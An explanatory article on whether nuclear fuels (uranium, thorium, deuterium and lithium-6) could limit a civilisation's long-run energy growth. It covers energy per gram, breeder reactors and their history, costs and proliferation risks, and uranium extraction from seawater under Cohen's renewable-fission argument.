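# Nuclear fuel as a limit on long-run growth: uranium from seawater, thorium and deuterium fusion

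## What would it mean for energy to limit a civilisation's growth?

Nuclear fuels are materials that release energy when their atomic nuclei split or join. Uranium and thorium are heavy metals found in small amounts in ordinary rock, and seawater also contains uranium. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, makes up a tiny share of the hydrogen in all water. Reactors can also turn part of lithium, the light metal used in batteries, into a fuel for fusion. These four materials hold far more energy than all the world's coal, oil and gas. How long a civilisation using them could keep increasing its energy use depends partly on what we mean by a limit.

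### Stock, rate and heat

Energy could limit a civilisation's growth in three ways. The civilisation could run out of fuel, as a cabin owner could run out of logs for the stove. It could be unable to extract and use fuel any faster, just as the owner can split and carry only so many logs an hour, however many are in the shed. Or the heat from its energy use could make its surroundings too hot, as the stove can make the cabin too hot even when the owner has plenty of logs and could carry more.

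A planet faces the same three limits. The *stock* of a fuel is the total energy, in joules, that using all of it would release. The *rate limit* is the greatest power, in watts (joules per second), at which people can collect the fuel or nature can renew it. The *heat limit* is the greatest power that people can release on Earth without unacceptable warming. The stock is an amount of energy and the other two are rates, so even a huge stock does not determine how much power people can use.

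Sunlight will keep arriving for billions of years, but the whole Earth receives only about 170,000 terawatts (TW, trillions of watts). Petroski and Wood (2012), in *Sustainable, Full-Scope Nuclear Fission Energy at Planetary Scale*, treat that rate as a hard ceiling on wind, solar and hydroelectric power together.

In 2026, a political conflict limited the rate at which oil and gas could be supplied, even though the fuel was still there under the Persian Gulf. Fighting in the Middle East closed the Strait of Hormuz to shipping in late February and cut off the Gulf's exports, according to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026). The world temporarily lost nearly 20% of its liquefied natural gas supply, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*. The agency ranks the crisis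 as the worst energy shock on record, as Evans (2026) reported in *IEA: ‘Largest energy shock in history’*.

The heat limit exists because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, including energy from reactors that emit no carbon dioxide. Catling, Krissansen-Totton and Robinson (2024), in *Potential technosignature from anomalously low deuterium/hydrogen (D/H) in planetary water*, average this heat over the Earth's surface. A thousand terawatts comes to about 2 watts per square metre, roughly the extra heating that carbon dioxide has caused so far. Ten thousand terawatts comes to 19.6 watts per square metre, which would warm the planet by about 15 °C, assuming 0.75 °C of warming per watt per square metre.

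### Why both splitting and joining release energy

An atomic nucleus consists of positively charged protons, which repel one another, and uncharged neutrons. The nuclear force holds them together. It is stronger than the repulsion but acts only between close neighbours. In a very light nucleus each particle has few neighbours, so the binding is weak. Electrical repulsion acts across the whole of a very heavy nucleus, so it adds up and weakens the binding. The most tightly bound nuclei lie in between, around iron and nickel.

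A nucleus's binding energy is the energy needed to pull it apart into single protons and neutrons. Physicists measure it in millions of electronvolts (MeV), and 1 MeV is 1.6 × 10⁻¹³ joules. Uranium has about 7.6 MeV of binding energy per particle, and the middle-sized nuclei it splits into have about 8.5. Each split, or fission, therefore releases roughly 0.9 MeV for each of some 236 particles, or about 200 MeV in total. Binding energy per particle peaks in middle-sized nuclei, so fusing light nuclei can also release energy. Deuterium has only 1.1 MeV per particle, while helium-4 has 7.1. In both fission and fusion, the products have slightly less mass than the ingredients, and the missing mass *m* appears as energy according to *E = mc²*.

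Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons but different numbers of neutrons. The number in an isotope's name is its total number of protons and neutrons. Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. When a uranium-235 nucleus absorbs a slow neutron, it usually splits and releases two or three new neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. A material that can sustain such a reaction with slow neutrons is *fissile*. Uranium-238 and thorium-232, which makes up almost all natural thorium, cannot, but they are *fertile*, meaning that after absorbing a neutron they decay into fissile material over days or weeks. Uranium-238 becomes plutonium-239, and thorium-232 becomes uranium-233.

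The fusion fuels deuterium and tritium are isotopes of hydrogen. An ordinary hydrogen nucleus is a single proton, while deuterium also has one neutron and tritium has two. Deuterium is stable, and Catling and colleagues calculate that a tonne of seawater contains about 35 grams of it. Tritium has a half-life of 12.3 years, so there is no natural deposit to mine, and a fusion plant that uses it has to make its own by surrounding the reaction with lithium. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, which makes up about 7.5% of natural lithium, the lithium splits into tritium and helium. (The more common lithium-7 also yields tritium, but much less readily.) Deuterium–tritium (D–T) fusion therefore uses up deuterium and lithium-6, while deuterium–deuterium (D–D) fusion needs only deuterium.

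### The energy in a gram

A gram of uranium contains 6.022 × 10²³ ÷ 238, or about 2.5 × 10²¹, nuclei. Fissioning all of them, at 200 MeV each, releases 8 × 10¹⁰ joules. Thorium nuclei weigh almost the same and release almost the same energy per gram. The physicist Weinberg (1959), in *Energy as an ultimate raw material*, put the energy from fission at 0.9 megawatt-days per gram, which is 7.8 × 10¹⁰ joules.

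Deuterium takes more steps. Two deuterium nuclei fuse into either tritium and a proton or helium-3 and a neutron, with nearly equal odds. The tritium or helium-3 then fuses with another deuterium nucleus. By either route, three deuterium nuclei end up as one helium-4 nucleus, one proton and one neutron:

3 D → ⁴He + p + n

Catling and colleagues find that the reaction chain loses 0.0238 atomic mass units, equivalent to 3.55 × 10⁻¹² joules. Dividing by three and multiplying by the number of atoms in a gram gives 3.53 × 10¹¹ joules per gram. That is about 2% too high, because they subtract the mass of a bare proton from the masses of atoms weighed with their electrons. Weinberg's 21.6 MeV for the same chain gives 3.45 × 10¹¹, and 3.5 × 10¹¹ is close enough to both. This figure assumes that the whole chain runs. Helium-3 needs higher temperatures to fuse, and if it stays unburned, the yield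 is about 30% lower by Weinberg's numbers.

Each lithium-6 nucleus supplies one tritium nucleus, and each D–T reaction releases 2.8 × 10⁻¹² joules. A gram of lithium-6 holds almost exactly 10²³ nuclei, so it yields 2.8 × 10¹¹ joules. Weinberg's figure of about 3.6 × 10¹¹ joules also includes the heat released when a neutron splits the lithium, so the lower figure is the more conservative estimate.

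The energy in a gram of coal depends on the coal's quality. The IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) equates 30 million tonnes with about 0.7 exajoules (EJ, 10¹⁸ joules), or 23,000 joules per gram. Weinberg's conversion gives 28,000. The table uses 25,000, a value between the two.

| Fuel | Assumed use | Joules per gram | Coal with the same energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | Burned in air | 2.5 × 10⁴ | 1 gram |
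| Uranium or thorium | Every nucleus fissioned | 8 × 10¹⁰ | 3 tonnes |
| Lithium-6 | Made into tritium for D–T fusion | 2.8 × 10¹¹ | 11 tonnes |
| Deuterium | Full D–D chain | 3.5 × 10¹¹ | 14 tonnes |

About two grams of uranium would replace ten tonnes of dry firewood. Deuterium fusion releases even more energy per gram than uranium fission. A single fission releases about ten times as much energy as the whole deuterium chain, but a uranium nucleus weighs about forty times as much as the three deuterium nuclei the chain consumes.

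### Present energy use and the fossil yardstick

The world used 600 EJ of primary energy in 2025, by the Energy Institute's count, or an average of 19.0 TW. Oil supplied 201 EJ, coal 166 EJ and natural gas 151 EJ. Nuclear power supplied 31 EJ, about 5% of the total. The count covers commercially traded fuels and modern renewables, so it excludes firewood that households gather.

Older totals for world energy use can't be compared directly with recent ones, because the *Statistical Review* changed its accounting in 2025. Evans and Nam (2026) explain in *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* that the review used to count wind and solar power as the fossil fuel that would have generated the same electricity, and now counts only the electricity itself. Catling and colleagues quote 595 EJ, or 18.9 TW, for 2021, which is on the old basis and would make energy use look almost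 flat over the next four years. On the new basis the 2021 figure is 560 EJ, so energy use rose by about 7%.

Primary energy also combines the heat from coal or nuclear fuel with the electricity from solar panels. Evans and Nam note that roughly two-thirds of all primary energy turns into waste heat before it does anything useful. Thermal power, the heat released per second before any conversion to electricity, is the better measure for nuclear fuels because fission and fusion energy reaches a power plant as heat, and all of it counts towards the heat limit whether or not it drives a turbine first.

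Petroski, an engineer at the reactor company TerraPower, and Wood estimate that technically recoverable conventional oil contains 1.4 × 10²² joules. Adding shale oil, tar sands, coal and gas brings the fossil fuel total to about 10²³ joules. If better technology doubled the recoverable amount and made it possible to extract the methane frozen under the seabed, the total might reach 4 × 10²³ joules, with a wide margin of error. At the 2025 rate of energy use, 10²³ joules would last about 170 years and 4 × 10²³ would last nearly 700. Complete fission of 1.25 million tonnes of uranium would also release 10²³ joules. Known deposits contain several times that much uranium, although today's reactors release under 1% of the energy in the uranium mined for them.

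### Why reserves do not give a date

Reserves are deposits that drilling has confirmed and that companies can extract profitably with present technology, so their size depends on price. Resources also include deposits that are too expensive to extract now, or that geologists expect but have not found. The German oil and gas association BVEG makes this distinction in *Erdöl* (2025) and warns that the reserve figure alone cannot show how long oil will last.

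Uranium is usually counted as *identified resources*, which the IAEA, the United Nations' nuclear agency, defines as reasonably assured and inferred deposits that miners could recover at stated market prices. *Sufficient uranium resources exist, however investments needed*, a summary by the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), gives a total of 7,934,500 tonnes at the start of 2023. This total includes only deposits that somebody has had a reason to look for. It excludes the uranium in ordinary granite, which averages about 4 grams per tonne.

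Dividing a fuel supply by yearly use gives a number of years that depends on which deposits are counted, so it isn't a forecast, though people often read it as one. Fetter (2009), in *How long will the world's uranium supplies last?*, gives figures that show this. Reactors then needed about 70,000 tonnes of uranium a year. At that rate, the 5.5 million tonnes already identified would have lasted 79 years. Adding another 10.5 million tonnes that the NEA expected but nobody had yet found extends this to about 230 years. Including the 4.5 billion tonnes in the sea extends it to 60,000 years, but that figure doesn't account for whether anyone could collect the uranium fast enough.

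Both numbers in the division also change over time. By the 2018 edition of the official uranium survey, identified resources at up to $130 per kilogram had risen to 6,142,200 tonnes, even though reactors had continued to consume uranium (NEA, 2019). The 2023 total is higher still, but it uses a different price ceiling, so not all of the increase is new ore. Estimates can also fall even without mining. The German geological survey's *Energy Study 2014* (BGR, 2014) cut its figure for the world's energy reserves by almost 6% in a year, to 37,646 EJ, because new evaluations lowered the amounts of coal and nuclear fuel. Oil and gas reserves grew in the same year despite higher production.

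Demand is also unsteady. Oil consumption grew by 7.8% a year before the price shock of 1973 and by 2.2% a year for some time after it. The Energy Institute calculates that at the earlier rate, the world would have reached its 2025 level of oil use by the mid-1980s. Petroski and Wood doubt that chemical fuels will ever run out completely, but expect them to become so expensive that only specialised users will still buy them.

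### Where the question came from

In *The Challenge of Man's Future*, the geochemist Harrison Brown (1954) asked what an industrial society would run on once its rich ores and fossil fuels were gone. He expected it to fall back on low-grade ores, rock, seawater and the Sun, and feared that if industry ever collapsed, it could never restart on such poor materials. Hubbert (1956), in *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels*, could name only a few authors, Brown among them, who had looked that far ahead. Brown, Bonner and Weir (1957) pointed out that the average grade of copper ore had fallen to a sixth of its 1900 level. They saw no fundamental lower limit on the grade that could be used, as long as there was a workable process and enough energy to run it. The supply of materials would then depend on energy. They imagined seven billion people using the equivalent of 70 billion tons of coal a year,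 roughly 60 TW, with about 65% of it from nuclear fuel. Weinberg soon took up the calculations for ordinary rock. Brown and his colleagues thought the potential energy supply was ample for a very long time, but were much less sure that anyone would develop it in time.

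## Why does the size of the fission supply depend on breeder reactors?

Today's reactors release under 1% of the energy in mined uranium. A breeder reactor, which makes at least as much fissile material as it consumes, could release nearly all of it.

### One kilogram, used once or used fully

A kilogram of natural uranium contains about 7 grams of uranium-235 and 993 grams of uranium-238. Complete fission would release 8.1 × 10¹³ joules, according to Petroski and Wood. Most nuclear power stations use light-water reactors, in which ordinary water carries heat from the core and slows the neutrons. These reactors need fuel with 4–5% uranium-235, so an enrichment plant first concentrates the uranium-235 in a small part of the material and leaves the rest as "tails". With 4.5% uranium-235 in the fuel and 0.25% in the tails, the plant produces about 108 grams of fuel and 892 grams of tails. The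 tails never enter a reactor, so nearly nine-tenths of the energy stays at the enrichment plant.

Of the 108 grams of fuel, about 6 grams fission, releasing roughly 5 × 10¹¹ joules. About a third of that energy comes from plutonium that forms in the fuel, so even an ordinary reactor breeds some fuel. After a few years too little fissile material remains to keep the reaction going, and operators remove the fuel. It still contains about 100 grams of uranium and roughly 1 gram of plutonium, and in a once-through system they treat both as waste.

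The industry's actual uranium needs give a similar result. *Fast Breeder Reactor Programs* (Cochran, Feiveson and colleagues, 2010) puts them at about 180 tonnes a year per gigawatt of generating capacity. If reactors run at 80–90% of capacity and turn a third of their heat into electricity, each kilogram yields 4.2–4.7 × 10¹¹ joules of heat, or 0.5–0.6% of its total fission energy. Petroski and Wood use 0.6%.

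A breeder can use the whole kilogram of uranium, including the enrichment tails. It turns uranium-238 into plutonium, some of which fissions where it forms. Radiation damage and the build-up of fission products force the operator to remove the fuel after about 9% of it has fissioned, on Petroski and Wood's assumptions. A reprocessing plant removes the fission products and makes the remaining uranium and plutonium into new fuel. On average, an atom goes through the reactor about eleven times before it fissions, and the only atoms lost are those the plant fails to recover.

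Published estimates of the gain from breeders differ widely. The physicist David MacKay used a factor of 60, the physicist Bernard Cohen about 100, and Petroski and Wood about 200. Fissioning all the uranium would yield 167 times as much energy as fissioning 0.6% of it, a figure Petroski and Wood round up to 200. From the same 0.6% baseline, MacKay's factor implies that 36% of the uranium fissions, and Cohen's implies 60%. Reprocessing losses could explain gaps this large. If 9% of the fuel fissions on each pass and reprocessing loses 1% of the remainder, 91% of the uranium eventually fissions and the gain is about 150. If the loss is 7%, the gain falls to about 100.

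Whether reactors breed fuel matters much more than which of these factors is used. The table applies each factor to the 7.93 million tonnes of identified uranium resources, as if uranium had to supply all 600 EJ that the world used in 2025.

| Share of uranium fissioned | Gain | Time identified resources would last |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6% (once-through) | 1 | 6 years |
| 36% (MacKay's factor) | 60 | 390 years |
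| 60% (Cohen's factor) | 100 | 640 years |
| 100% | 167 | 1,070 years |

Breeding also increases the amount of uranium worth collecting. Cochran and colleagues calculate that uranium at $130 per kilogram adds about 0.3 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour, or about 5% of the cost of electricity from a new light-water reactor. If a breeder got a hundred times as much energy from each kilogram, its operator could pay $13,000 per kilogram and the uranium cost per kilowatt-hour would be the same. At that price, very poor ores and even the uranium in seawater become affordable.

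### Counting neutrons

A reactor can breed only if each fission leaves enough spare neutrons. Physicists write η (eta) for the average number of neutrons released for each neutron that the fissile nuclei absorb. This average is lower than the number released per fission, because some nuclei absorb a neutron without splitting.

Suppose that fissile nuclei absorb 100 neutrons, which uses up 100 of the nuclei. To keep the chain reaction steady, another 100 neutrons must reach fissile nuclei, and to replace the fuel, a further 100 must reach fertile ones. Some neutrons also escape from the reactor or are absorbed by steel, coolant, control rods and fission products. So η, the average number of neutrons released per neutron absorbed by fissile nuclei, has to be comfortably more than 2.

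For plutonium-239 and fast neutrons, Weinberg put η at about 2.9. The 100 absorbed neutrons then produce 290, which leaves 90 after 100 have continued the chain and 100 have replaced the fuel. If 60 of those go to waste, uranium-238 can absorb the last 30, and the reactor makes 130 plutonium nuclei for every 100 it uses up. Its *breeding ratio*, the number of fissile nuclei made for each one destroyed, is 1.3. In general

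breeding ratio = η − 1 − losses,

where the losses are also counted per neutron absorbed in fissile material. (The formula leaves out the fast neutrons that split uranium-238 directly, which help somewhat.) Weinberg's value of η is on the high side for most of the reactors that engineers went on to build. Oxide fuel slows the neutrons a little, and η is then nearer 2.5.

Slow neutrons are much worse for breeding with plutonium. More than a quarter of the plutonium-239 nuclei that absorb a slow neutron turn into plutonium-240 instead of splitting, so η falls to about 2.1. That leaves about ten spare neutrons for every hundred absorbed, too few to cover the losses in a practical reactor. The uranium-233 made from thorium has a higher η with slow neutrons, which is why thorium breeding doesn't need fast neutrons.

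Reactors can use only a small share of natural uranium unless their breeding ratio, the number of fissile nuclei made for each one destroyed, is close to 1. Light-water reactors have a ratio of about 0.6. With perfect reprocessing, the original uranium-235 would yield 0.6 times as much plutonium, which would in turn yield 0.36 times the original amount, and so on. Weinberg's formula for the sum is 1/(1 − breeding ratio), which gives 2.5 times the initial fissile material. Since uranium-235 makes up 0.7% of natural uranium, less than 2% of the uranium would fission. At a ratio of 0.9, the share would still be only 7%. At 1.0, the sum has no limit, and all the uranium-238 can become fuel.

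### How fast could breeders multiply?

A reactor with a breeding ratio of exactly 1 produces enough fissile material to keep itself going but none to start another. The *doubling time* is the time a breeder takes to build up enough surplus fissile material for a second reactor like itself. Weinberg calculates it as 1 divided by the product of the fraction of the fissile inventory destroyed each year and the breeding ratio minus 1. The inventory has to include fuel that is cooling or being reprocessed as well as fuel in the core.

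A breeder that produces 1 gigawatt of electricity from 2.5 gigawatts of heat destroys about a tonne of fissile material a year. With an inventory of 5 tonnes and a breeding ratio of 1.3, it gains 0.3 tonnes a year and needs 17 years to double its stock. A large fleet that pools its surpluses to start new reactors continually would grow by 6% a year and double in about 12 years. At that rate, a fleet with 1 TW of thermal power would reach 19 TW, about the world's present energy use, in roughly 50 years and 100 TW in under 80, if people could build the reactors that fast.

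The breeding rate therefore limits how fast a reactor fleet can grow, however much uranium-238 is available. With the same inventory, a breeding ratio of 1.15 supports growth of only 3% a year, which Petroski and Wood take as the long-run trend of the twentieth century. Fleets of some designs could hardly grow at all on the fuel they breed. World Nuclear News' *Key equipment installed in BREST-OD-300 turbine hall* (2026) gives the specifications of a lead-cooled breeder that Russia is building. BREST-OD-300 will hold 20.6 tonnes of fuel at an effective enrichment of about 13.5%, or about 2.8 tonnes of fissile material, and its breeding ratio is 1.05. At its full thermal power of 700 megawatts, it would produce a surplus of less than 14 kilograms a year, so doubling its fissile inventory would take about 200 years. BREST is designed to use uranium fully, but a growing fleet would need plutonium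 or enriched uranium from elsewhere.

Enriched uranium could supply much of the fissile material needed to start breeders. Petroski and Wood estimate that about 8 tonnes of uranium-235 would start one breeder of 3 gigawatts thermal. Extracting that much takes around 1,700 tonnes of natural uranium, so today's identified resources could start about 4,700 reactors with a combined thermal power of 14 TW. A 100 TW fleet would need about 57 million tonnes. Cochran and colleagues think that prospectors could still find 50–126 million tonnes recoverable at up to $130 per kilogram, so there may be enough for a fleet of that size. Each reactor needs its starting load only once.

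### What fast neutrons demand of a reactor

Fast neutrons are much less likely than slow ones to cause fission, so designers have to pack the fissile nuclei closer together. According to the engineering encyclopedia Thermopedia, the best mixture for large fast reactors is 0.15 to 0.25 parts of plutonium to one of uranium. This is why starting a breeder takes tonnes of plutonium. Most designs surround the core with a "blanket" of natural or depleted uranium, some of which becomes plutonium as it absorbs escaping neutrons.

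Water can't be the coolant, because collisions with its hydrogen nuclei slow the neutrons. The densely loaded core is also small for its power, so the coolant has to remove heat very efficiently. Nearly every fast reactor has used liquid sodium. Cochran and colleagues acknowledge that sodium has a safety advantage. It boils at 883 °C, so it can stay liquid at low pressure, whereas the water in a pressurised reactor is at more than 150 atmospheres and flashes into steam if a large pipe breaks. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water, and only thin metal walls separate the two in the steam generators. Lead, which BREST uses, avoids sodium fires, though no power station has yet run on a lead-cooled reactor.

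Reprocessing would have to become a very large industry. Petroski and Wood calculate that breeders supplying a world that uses 100 TW of fission heat would fission 41,000 tonnes of uranium a year, less than today's mines produce for a far smaller supply of energy. But each pass through a reactor would use only 9% of the fuel, so plants would have to process 460,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. This would take about 600 plants as large as the largest commercial ones today, each serving around 50 reactors. Supplying the 19 TW the world uses today would take more than a hundred.

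Petroski and Wood prefer the travelling wave reactor, which avoids reprocessing and which TerraPower was then developing. Neutrons from a burning region breed plutonium in neighbouring fuel, where it then burns. The metal around the fuel has to survive far more radiation than in other reactors. With existing alloys, they expect the reactor to fission about 20% of the uranium before the rest is thrown away. That is a 33-fold gain over a once-through light-water reactor, well below even MacKay's factor.

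### Seventy-five years of fast reactors

During the Second World War, scientists in the American atomic bomb programme came up with the idea of a reactor that makes more fuel than it uses. The small American reactor EBR-I started in 1951 and soon confirmed that breeding worked. France later measured a breeding ratio of about 1.16 in Phénix, a full power station, by reprocessing its fuel and weighing the plutonium. By one count in Power Magazine, countries have built 20 sodium-cooled prototype and demonstration reactors, with more than 400 reactor-years of operation between them. The table lists the larger ones, with data mostly from Cochran and colleagues.

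| Reactor | Country | Electrical power (MW) | Operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi 1 | United States | 66 | 1963–72 |
| BN-350 | Soviet Union, later Kazakhstan | 350, partly used for desalination | 1972–99 |
| Phénix | France | 250 | 1973–2009 |
| PFR | United Kingdom | 250 | 1974–94 |
| BN-600 | Soviet Union, later Russia | 600 | 1980– |
| Superphénix | France | 1,240 | 1985–98 |
| Monju | Japan | 280 | 1994–95, briefly in 2010 |
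| BN-800 | Russia | about 800 | 2014– |

Several of these breeder reactors had serious problems. Part of Fermi 1's core melted in 1966. Monju leaked sodium in December 1995, about twenty months after its first chain reaction, and the resulting fire kept it shut for more than fourteen years. Superphénix cost about $14 billion in 2007 dollars and spent long periods out of service before the French government closed it. As early as 1956, the American admiral Hyman Rickover, who had tried a sodium-cooled reactor for submarines, called such reactors "expensive to build, complex to operate" and slow to repair.

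BN-600 has a much better record. It had more than two dozen sodium leaks in its first decades, and about half of them caught fire, but its operators learned to contain and repair them. The IAEA reported in 1984 that the reactor had produced 72% of its maximum possible output in the previous year. It has been running for 46 years. A country willing to persist can evidently run a sodium-cooled reactor as a power station. However, Russia loaded its demonstration reactors mainly with enriched uranium, so they showed that the machinery works but did not run the full plutonium cycle.

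### Russia, India and China in late 2026

Russia is the furthest along with breeder reactors. Its BN-600 and BN-800 both generate electricity, and the state company Rosatom is building another reactor, BREST, at Seversk in Siberia, with plants on the same site to make and reprocess its fuel. Construction began in 2021, and the reactor was originally due to start operating in 2026. World Nuclear News reported that in October 2026 Rosatom was still completing the turbine's foundation. Assembly of the 160-tonne basket for the core started in November, according to RuNews24.ru's *Создают сердце реактора будущего* (2026). Rosatom plans to run the reactor as a demonstration for about ten years before commercial operation and, if all goes well, to build a 1,200-megawatt version.

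India's 500-megawatt Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor achieved its first self-sustaining chain reaction on 6 April 2026, according to the government's Press Information Bureau in *A New Chapter in India's Nuclear Journey* (2026). It is the forerunner of a planned group of six, according to Physics World's *India’s first fast-breeder nuclear reactor achieves criticality* (2026). Construction began in 2004, and the reactor was due to start in 2010. Its estimated cost has risen from 34.9 billion to 81.8 billion rupees, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *India's Prototype Fast Breeder Reactor reaches criticality* (2026). The plant that will reprocess its fuel was due in 2014, and the government now expects it in December 2029. Until it opens, India can breed plutonium in the reactor but can't recover it at the plant for the next load of fuel.

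China has run a 20-megawatt experimental fast reactor since 2010 and has built a 600-megawatt one, the CFR-600. World Nuclear Association's *Fast Neutron Reactors* lists the CFR-600 among current reactors, but that list also includes several still under construction. Outside observers think the first unit began running at low power in 2023. China has published little about its performance since, so it provides less evidence than its size would suggest.

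### Proven technology or commercial failure?

Breeding works, but no country has found it cheaper than buying more uranium. In a history published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of arms-control experts, Cochran and colleagues argue that breeder programmes rested on four assumptions that proved wrong: uranium would become scarce, breeders would become competitive with light-water reactors, they would be as safe and reliable, and the weapons risk would be manageable. Gennadi Pshakin, who wrote the history's chapter on Russia, rejects its pessimistic conclusions about the future of breeders.

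Demonstration breeders typically cost more than twice as much per kilowatt as water-cooled reactors of similar size. Cochran and colleagues say mass production could narrow the gap, but doubt it would shrink below 25%, or about $1,000 per kilowatt at the time. That difference adds 1.3 cents to the cost of each kilowatt-hour, while uranium at $130 per kilogram adds only 0.3 cents. The uranium price would therefore have to exceed $560 per kilogram before savings on uranium alone could cover the breeder's extra cost, and reprocessing costs would raise that threshold.

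Petroski and Wood instead attribute the stall in breeder development to plentiful conventional uranium, to governments building breeders for research and never as a commercial series, and to the United States turning against reprocessing in the 1970s. The IAEA's *Shrinking nuclear waste and increasing efficiency for a sustainable energy future* also cites the discovery of new uranium deposits, along with technical and materials problems. Petroski's employer was developing a breeder, so his optimism about future costs deserves some caution. But it is hard to dispute that plentiful uranium held breeders back, which limits what we can infer about the long run from their commercial failure.

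Cochran and colleagues estimate that there are 50–126 million tonnes of undiscovered low-cost uranium, enough to meet the demand they expected in 2030 for 500 to 1,000 years. That demand comes from a nuclear industry that supplies a small part of the world's energy. If once-through reactors supplied all of today's energy use, they would need about 1.2 million tonnes a year, and the same uranium would last between 40 and 100 years. At 100 TW it would last 20 years at most. A civilisation that runs on fission would therefore need breeder reactors or a much larger source of uranium.

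Safety is harder to judge at that scale. Petroski and Wood want the chance of a significant radioactive release to be no more than one in a million per year for each of 30,000 reactors, which would mean about one release worldwide every 33 years. Four hundred reactor-years of experience is too little to establish a rate that low. At least until the fleet was very large, engineers would have to rely on calculation and on designs that shut down and cool themselves without power or operators.

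Breeding plutonium creates a weapons risk because plutonium is a different element from uranium, so ordinary chemical methods can separate the two, as the physicist Tom Murphy explains in Do the Math's *Nuclear Options*. Uranium-235 is harder to separate from uranium-238 because they behave almost identically, which is a major obstacle to making a uranium bomb. India's first nuclear explosion, in 1974, used plutonium from a reprocessing programme that the country had justified partly by its plans for breeders.

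Designers have tried to reduce this danger. BREST has no blanket, where the plutonium best suited to weapons would form, and its plants are meant to recycle plutonium on site without completely purifying it. A travelling wave reactor would need no reprocessing. These measures make theft or diversion harder, but plutonium from ordinary power-reactor fuel can still be made to explode, and a government that owns a reprocessing plant can run it differently. Petroski and Wood accept that political will is essential here but leave policy out of their analysis.

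The risk of weapons proliferation is hard to leave out because breeders would produce so much plutonium. If breeders with reprocessing supplied today's 19 TW, plants would handle about 87,000 tonnes of spent fuel a year. At 10% plutonium, a fairly low share for such fuel, that is 8,700 tonnes of plutonium. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so an accounting error of 0.1% would hide enough plutonium for about a thousand bombs every year.

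## How much uranium is in the sea, and how fast could it be drawn?

The sea contains billions of tonnes of uranium, and rivers keep adding more. Operators of breeder reactors could afford to collect it. People could extract uranium only as fast as rivers supply it, or they could use up what is already there, and the two choices lead to very different amounts of power.

### The stock

In water that contains oxygen, uranium joins with carbonate to form an ion that stays dissolved. It remains in the sea for so long that currents spread it almost evenly. Dunk, Mills and Jenkins (2002), in *A reevaluation of the oceanic uranium budget for the Holocene*, give its concentration as 13.9 billionths of a mole per kilogram of seawater, which is 3.3 micrograms per kilogram, or 3.3 parts per billion. (Thorium oxide hardly dissolves, so the sea contains very little thorium.) The ocean's mass is about 1.37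 × 10¹⁸ tonnes, so the sea holds

3.3 × 10⁻⁹ × 1.37 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁹ tonnes of uranium.

The sea holds nearly 570 times as much uranium as the identified resources on land. This estimate is fairly reliable because oceanographers know the ocean's mass well and find much the same uranium concentration wherever they sample.

At 8.1 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram, breeders could in principle get about 3.6 × 10²⁶ joules from this uranium, or 3,600 times the energy in recoverable fossil fuels. Once-through reactors would get 0.6% of that, or 2.2 × 10²⁴ joules.

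| Reactors | Energy from the sea's uranium | Duration at 19 TW | Duration at 100 TW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once-through | 2.2 × 10²⁴ joules | 3,600 years | 700 years |
| Breeders | 3.6 × 10²⁶ joules | 600,000 years | 115,000 years |

The nuclear engineer Touran (2020) starts from a slightly smaller stock and gets similar durations for present energy use, about 3,700 years without breeders and 530,000 with them. All these figures depend on collecting every atom of uranium, and they leave out what rivers would add in the meantime.

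### Cohen's case for a renewable fuel

Cohen (1983), in *Breeder reactors*, argued that fission is a renewable energy source because rivers carry uranium into the sea. He used "renewable" to mean that people could go on using as much fission energy as before, at about the same cost, for as long as the Sun shines on the Earth much as it does now, which he put at 5 billion years.

Rivers carry about 3.2 × 10¹³ tonnes of water to the sea each year. Cohen took their average uranium content to be one part per billion, which gives an inflow of 32,000 tonnes of uranium a year. At that rate, rivers would take only 140,000 years to deliver as much uranium as the sea now holds. The sea is far older than that, so uranium must also be leaving it. Much of it becomes insoluble in oxygen-free mud. Corals and shells take up some of the rest, and some enters the volcanic rock of the seafloor.

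Cohen assumed that the sea loses a fixed fraction of its uranium each year. If *Q* is the amount in the sea, *S* the yearly inflow and λ the fraction lost each year, then

dQ/dt = S − λQ.

The amount stops changing when inflow and loss are equal, at *Q₀ = S*/λ. With Cohen's figure of 4.6 billion tonnes for the stock and an inflow of 32,000 tonnes a year, 1/λ is 140,000 years. This is the residence time, the average time an atom of uranium spends dissolved in the sea. Geochemists still model the losses this way. *Upper limits on the extent of seafloor anoxia during the PETM*, a study of an ancient warm period, models every route by which uranium leaves the sea as scaling with the concentration of uranium in the water.

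Now suppose that people withdraw *R* tonnes a year. The equation becomes

dQ/dt = S − R − λQ,

and the amount settles at a lower level, *Q = Q₀*(1 − *R/S*). As the sea becomes more dilute, less uranium goes into the sediment. In the end people are collecting uranium that the seabed would otherwise have taken. The change is very slow, with a time constant of 140,000 years.

Uranium is harder to collect from a more dilute sea. Cohen assumed that the cost per kilogram would rise in inverse proportion to the concentration, and he accepted a doubling. The concentration could then fall by half, and people could extract half the uranium that flows into the sea, or 16,000 tonnes a year. He thought they could keep this up for hundreds of millions of years.

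Rivers get their uranium from erosion of the Earth's crust, so the total amount in the crust also limits supply over 5 billion years. Cohen put that total at 6.5 × 10¹³ tonnes and supposed that people would use half of it. Over that time, this comes to 6,500 tonnes a year, a fifth of his figure for the river inflow. The concentration of uranium in the sea would fall to 80% of its present level, and the cost of uranium would rise by 25%.

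He calculated that a breeder with an efficiency of 37% would produce one gigawatt of electricity for a year from each tonne. The higher withdrawal therefore supports 16,000 gigawatts of electricity, or about 43 TW of thermal power, and the lower one 6,500 gigawatts, or 17 to 18 TW. (Cohen's energy per gram is slightly high. With 8.1 × 10¹³ joules per kilogram, the two figures are 41 and 17 TW.)

Cohen's lower rate would supply nearly all of the 19 TW that the world now uses, and his higher rate would supply a little over twice the 19 TW. His argument therefore supports very long use of seawater uranium but very little growth in energy use. If energy use rose by 2% a year, it would reach the higher rate in about 40 years, and on Cohen's terms it could not rise further for the rest of the 5 billion years.

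### How much uranium do rivers bring?

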